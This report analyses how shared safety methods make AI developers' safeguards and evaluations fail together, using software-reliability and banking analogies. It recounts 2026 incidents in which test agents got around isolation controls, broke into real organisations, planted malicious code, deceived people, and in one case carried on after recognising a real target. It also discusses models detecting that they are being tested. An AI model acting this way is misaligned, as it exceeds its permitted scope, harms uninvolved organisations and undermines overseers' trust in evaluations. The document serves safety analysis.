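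The European Union's rule on training data shows the effect of law more clearly, because the industry had not already taken up the practice as a group. The rule requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on. When enforcement began on 2 August 2026, many companies had recently published one. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 summaries and thought that about 20 more were due (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By that count, developers had published roughly two-thirds of the required summaries in the first week that they could be punished for not doing so.

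AI developers took some of their most visible precautions of 2026 in response to incidents and direct government orders, rather than by copying a rival's good practice. OpenAI changed its security after the Hugging Face breach. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, within days of its release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

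But as models become more capable, a company has to do more each year just to keep the risk where it was. Suppose a developer improves its safeguards so that they stop 95% of misuse attempts instead of 90%. Half as many attempts now succeed. If its new model also makes each success four times as damaging, the expected harm has doubled, even though the developer would score better on a checklist of safeguards.

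## When shared practices produce shared failures

A developer that adopts its rivals' safety methods also adopts the gaps in those methods. This matters more because safeguards tend to fail on the same hard cases even when they are developed independently, and sharing methods and evaluators increases the overlap.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

In a 1985 paper on critical software, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically that separate teams writing the same program will make related mistakes whenever some inputs are harder than others. Engineers had hoped the mistakes would be unrelated, so that one program would usually be right when another was wrong.

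The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. Suppose that a case *x*, such as a particular way of attacking a model, defeats a safeguard with probability *t*(*x*). Two teams build safeguards separately, using the same general methods. On that case both fail with probability *t*(*x*)². Averaging over all the cases that might come up gives

P(both fail) = E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*),

where E is the average and Var(*t*), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. Independent failures would give only (E[*t*])². The variance is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise, so differences in difficulty always make joint failure more likely.

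Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with *t* = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with *t* = 0.82. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82). Both fail 6.8% of the time (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²), and nearly all of those failures come from the hard cases. A third safeguard of the same kind lowers the joint failure rate only to 5.5%. If the failures were independent, the rate would be 0.1%.

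| | If failures were independent | With shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| A given safeguard fails | 10% | 10% |
| Both safeguards fail | 1% | 6.8% |
| At least one fails | 19% | 13.2% |

Similarity between safeguards weakens protection when harm requires all of them to fail. A criminal who wants a model's help may have to get past its training to refuse, then a filter on its answers, then staff who watch for suspicious accounts. If the same unusual request defeats all three, the filter and the staff add little protection beyond the training.

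Using similar safeguards helps when a single failure is enough to cause harm, as when either of two developers could let a dangerous model escape. Similar safeguards tend to fail at the same time, so there are fewer occasions when at least one fails. The chance of at least one failure still can't be lower than the weakest safeguard's own failure rate, so in this situation improving the weakest safeguard matters more than varying the methods.

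### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the engineers' hope. Students at two American universities each independently wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted 27 programs, each of which had passed 200 trial cases, and ran them all on a million random inputs.

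Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that the same difficult inputs exposed.

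Having several programs still helped. Based on the published counts, an average program was wrong about 700 times in a million, and a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have been wrong about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong about once. Critics objected that professional teams with stricter procedures would have shared fewer faults. That is possible, but the frontier developers' safety staff also share much of their training and have often worked for one another's employers.

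### Banks with the same models and the same ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks measured their risk in similar ways. A common measure was value at risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on, say, one day in a hundred. A simple version multiplies the amount the bank holds by 2.33 times the usual daily price swing. A bank with $10 billion of shares that usually move 1% a day has a value at risk of $233 million. If the usual movement doubles to 2%, so does the value at risk, and a bank that must stay within its old limit has to sell $5 billion of shares. That is prudent for one bank, but if ten banks do it on the same day, they sell $50 billion of shares into a falling market. Prices then swing more, which raises value at risk, and the banks have to sell again. The economist Avinash Persaud warned of this in 2000.

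Banks and investors relied on three credit rating agencies to judge securities built from American mortgages, and banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated ones. The agencies' models gave too little weight to the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and the ratings spread that mistake to the banks and investors who relied on them. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). An investor who held fifty such securities looked diversified, but all fifty depended on house prices not falling nationwide.

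In *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Nicholas Beale and colleagues (2011) modelled the conflict between what is safest for one bank and what is safest for the banking system. Each bank in the model divides its money among several assets and fails if it loses too much. The safest choice for a single bank is usually to spread its money evenly, but if every bank does that, they all hold the same portfolio and would fail at the same time.

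An invented example with two banks and two assets shows the trade-off. Each year, each asset has an 8% chance of a moderate crash and a 2% chance of a severe one. A severe crash ruins any bank with at least half its money in that asset. A moderate crash ruins only a bank with all its money in that asset, unless both assets crash.

| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each |
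|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Both fail in the same year | 1% | 4.6% |

If the banks spread their money, each bank's risk falls by more than half, but a joint collapse becomes 4.6 times as likely. The public is still better off unless a joint collapse does more than five times as much damage as a single failure. Beale and colleagues likewise argue that the more a regulator fears simultaneous failures, the more it should want banks to diversify in different ways.

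The ratings are a better comparison than forced selling, because several AI developers also rely on the judgement of a few outside specialists. Developers have no close equivalent of forced selling, in which one bank's response to danger directly worsens the danger for others.

### What the safety frameworks have in common

The twelve published safety frameworks largely cover the same dangers, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

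| Danger | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Hacking or malicious software | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control or misalignment, by name | 3 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |

Weapons and hacking may be the most serious dangers, so agreement on them doesn't show a blind spot. The count for loss of control is low partly because two more frameworks cover related abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, under other labels.

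Companies' internal use of models before release is a clearer gap. It isn't one of the nine elements METR found to be common, and many of the promised safeguards take effect only when a company releases a model. OpenAI's framework goes further than most by requiring some safeguards during development. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warned that a model could do harm before release through misuse by insiders, theft or its own autonomous actions.

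The companies probably share this gap because they started from the same assumptions. In 2023 a frontier model mostly answered questions, so a company could reasonably treat release as the start of the danger. By 2026 models could work alone for hours with software tools, but safety practices were still designed around release. California's law and Anthropic's newer reports now address internal use. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress had outpaced several safety practices and that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

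### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, developers and evaluators discovered that AI agents taking hacking tests had acted on real computer systems. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became public first. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish without human direction. Two other testing organisations then reported incidents involving several developers' models.

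| Who ran the tests | Whose models | How the agents reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's, chiefly a model built only for internal research | They got around the controls meant to isolate them | Broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own research systems |
| Irregular, a security testing company | Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's | A mistake had left the connection open | Broke into the systems of real organisations |
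| UK AISI | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | UK AISI had deliberately allowed it | Tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and to deceive real people |

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a far higher rate, with agents taking unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. A human reviewer rejected the agents' malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

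The test designs had more in common than the agents' routes to the internet, which differed each time and so can't be the common cause. All three organisations told agents to break into something. They also reduced the models' safeguards, because they wanted to measure the models' skill rather than the quality of the filters. None had monitoring that stopped the agents before they acted on real systems.

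Very hard tasks seem to have contributed in two of the three cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. At UK AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to wrongly believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules.

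The organisations made these choices on the assumption that a test is fairly safe, because its targets are imaginary and the public can't use the model yet. Anthropic wrote that a range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". UK AISI described its settings as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. This is the best-documented case so far of several organisations in the industry missing the same risk for much the same reason.

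Developers can make the same mistake without copying it from one another. Any competent tester, for example, would think of switching off a filter that hides what a model can do. An information cascade can lead many organisations to the same error, but Eckhardt and Lee's result holds without one.

The test designs don't explain everything either. Common test practices gave the models an opportunity to break the rules, but some models were much more likely than others to do so. Under UK AISI's conditions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while five other models didn't break them in any of the remaining 44. Some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to complete the task properly. In four of Anthropic's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. OpenAI found that earlier training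 had reinforced similar cheating in the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### One evaluator, three developers

Oversights at one testing firm, Irregular, led to security incidents at three competing developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. An Irregular engineer had invented a name for a fictional company in a test scenario, and the name matched a real, little-known website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' later disclosures to that one scenario, although Anthropic also found incidents in two others.

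Each developer had a good reason to hire Irregular. Anthropic says that outside partners offer "environments and scenarios more diverse than we could build alone". A bank in Beale's model reasons the same way. An outside tester makes each company's tests more varied, but when rivals hire the same tester, their tests become more alike.

A single developer would have had trouble spotting the fault. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a company that ran 5,000 simulations would have about a 61% chance of seeing none. Irregular also usually had only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which left little time to check logs by hand.

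The government institutes also serve overlapping groups of developers. UK AISI has worked with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere at the same time, and added Microsoft in May 2026. The American government's testing centre has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The two institutes test some models together, and many other evaluators use UK AISI's software.

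### Tests that mislead everyone in the same direction

A second evaluator can't correct an error that it shares with the first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that success on a task proves that a model has an ability, so tests establish a lower bound on what it can do. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better attempt might have succeeded.

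One source of this error is the limit that standard tests place on how much computing power an agent can use. UK AISI showed in July 2026 that raising the limit changed both the measured ability of models and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. If five evaluators all stop an agent after one hour, when it would have succeeded after three, they will agree that the model is harmless, but the last four results will add almost no evidence to the first.

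A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it behaves well only for that reason, every developer that relies on such tests will overestimate how safe its models are. Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on AISI's pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

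The July incidents show that the opposite error, mistaking reality for a test, is dangerous too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Either error can produce misleading results, and adding more tests of the same type corrects neither.

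UK AISI (2026) and Anthropic separately studied why Mythos 5 behaved as it did in the same incident, and their findings show how hard such evidence can be to interpret. Both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they detected that they were being tested. If only one organisation had studied the incident, readers might have accepted its explanation as settled.

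A flaw in a shared test can last a long time because people rarely look for it while nothing goes wrong. Barkett and colleagues note that when a model passes its tests and causes no trouble after release, companies take this as proof both that the model is safe and that the tests work. The reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant corroded for years amid similar confidence.

### What developers gain from common methods

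Common methods are still useful, because if three companies measure hacking ability in three different ways, nobody can tell whose model is the most dangerous. In July 2026, a ten-member international network of testing institutes completed its first common guidance for outside evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreed methods should make results easier to compare. The guidance includes advice on drawing out a model's full abilities, the element found in the fewest published frameworks, so following it would help the weakest developers most.

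Developers with similar tests can also learn quickly from one another's failures. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases and stopped all its hacking tests. It found its three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular warned OpenAI about a related incident on 29 July. Within about a week, OpenAI's disclosure had exposed faults at Anthropic and at Irregular, a supplier to both companies.

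This is strong evidence that shared errors can be corrected in many places at once, but the correction began only when OpenAI went public. If it had kept quiet, developers using similar methods would have shared the fault without learning of the remedy. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either.

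Using different detection methods also helped, because no single method found all the incidents. Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed suspicious activity in their own systems, Anthropic searched transcripts, and UK AISI's security staff saw unusual data leaving the network.

Developers also differ more than their published policies suggest. The three leading companies set different thresholds for hacking, and OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models in 2025. These differences protect the group only if they occur where the shared methods are weak. Different thresholds for the same test, for example, don't help if the test misses the danger.

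### Setting a minimum and varying the rest

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If method A fails on a case with probability *t*ₐ and method B with probability *t*ᵦ, then

P(both fail) = E[*t*ₐ] × E[*t*ᵦ] + Cov(*t*ₐ, *t*ᵦ).

Cov, the covariance, is positive when the same cases are hard for both methods. Unlike the variance, it can be negative. For example, the earlier safeguard fails 82% of the time on a hard tenth of cases and 2% of the time on the rest. If a second method has the same failure rates but a different hard tenth, both fail together only 0.36% of the time, compared with 6.8% when the hard tenth is the same.

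Adding a less reliable method can prevent more joint failures than adding a second copy of the standard one. Suppose the added method misses 20% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones. Both methods then fail together 2% of the time, compared with 6.8% for two copies, but the chance that at least one fails rises from 13.2% to 28%. Such a method is useful as an extra layer but dangerous if a developer uses it in place of the standard one. A common minimum requirement guards against that substitution.

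Aircraft makers have used this approach for decades. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two kinds of flight-control computer with different processors and separately written software, so that one design fault is less likely to disable both. All the computers must meet the same safety regulations.

An AI standard could similarly specify what a developer must show and leave the method open. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If a standard required each developer to show that its agents can't harm outsiders during a test, one company might cut off internet access entirely, as Irregular has reportedly done for now. Another might allow a few approved connections and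 watch every action as it happens.

A third option is to simulate everything. UK AISI did this before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using language models to simulate the computer systems under attack, so nothing real was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A simulation may be less realistic than a live test, and a model may recognise it. But the two methods have different weaknesses, so using both should catch more than two live tests would.

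When developers can choose their own methods, a weak safety argument can pass as a different approach. California's law already lets developers describe thin safety practices. Reviewers therefore need enough expertise to reject a poor safety case, and few people outside the companies have it. UK AISI does, but it says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Hiring more evaluators won't necessarily add variety, as the 27 student programs showed. An industry body could check whether evaluators miss the same faults by planting known ones in test models. Suppose it plants 200 faults and two evaluators each miss 20. They should miss about two of the same faults if their mistakes are unrelated, but about 14 if both find the same cases hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's example. Developers would then gain more from a new method than from a third evaluator of the same kind. UK AISI has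 already run a related exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting models that hide their abilities.

Because of the July incidents, testers are now moving towards new common rules. UK AISI tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its tests before resuming most of its work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Irregular is writing a paper on best practice for containing such tests, and OpenAI plans to take part (OpenAI, 2026).

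Containment suits a common rule because one escaped agent anywhere can do the damage. Checking every route to the internet before a test begins takes little work, and no company benefits from differing on whether to do it. Variety is most valuable in the search for dangers that nobody has listed yet, since a discovery by one developer can warn all the others. But a developer that pays for an unusual search bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals, so it will tend to spend on the tests that customers and regulators already expect. Governments or the planned standards authority could pay several evaluators to look in different places, provided they publish their methods and tell every developer what they find.
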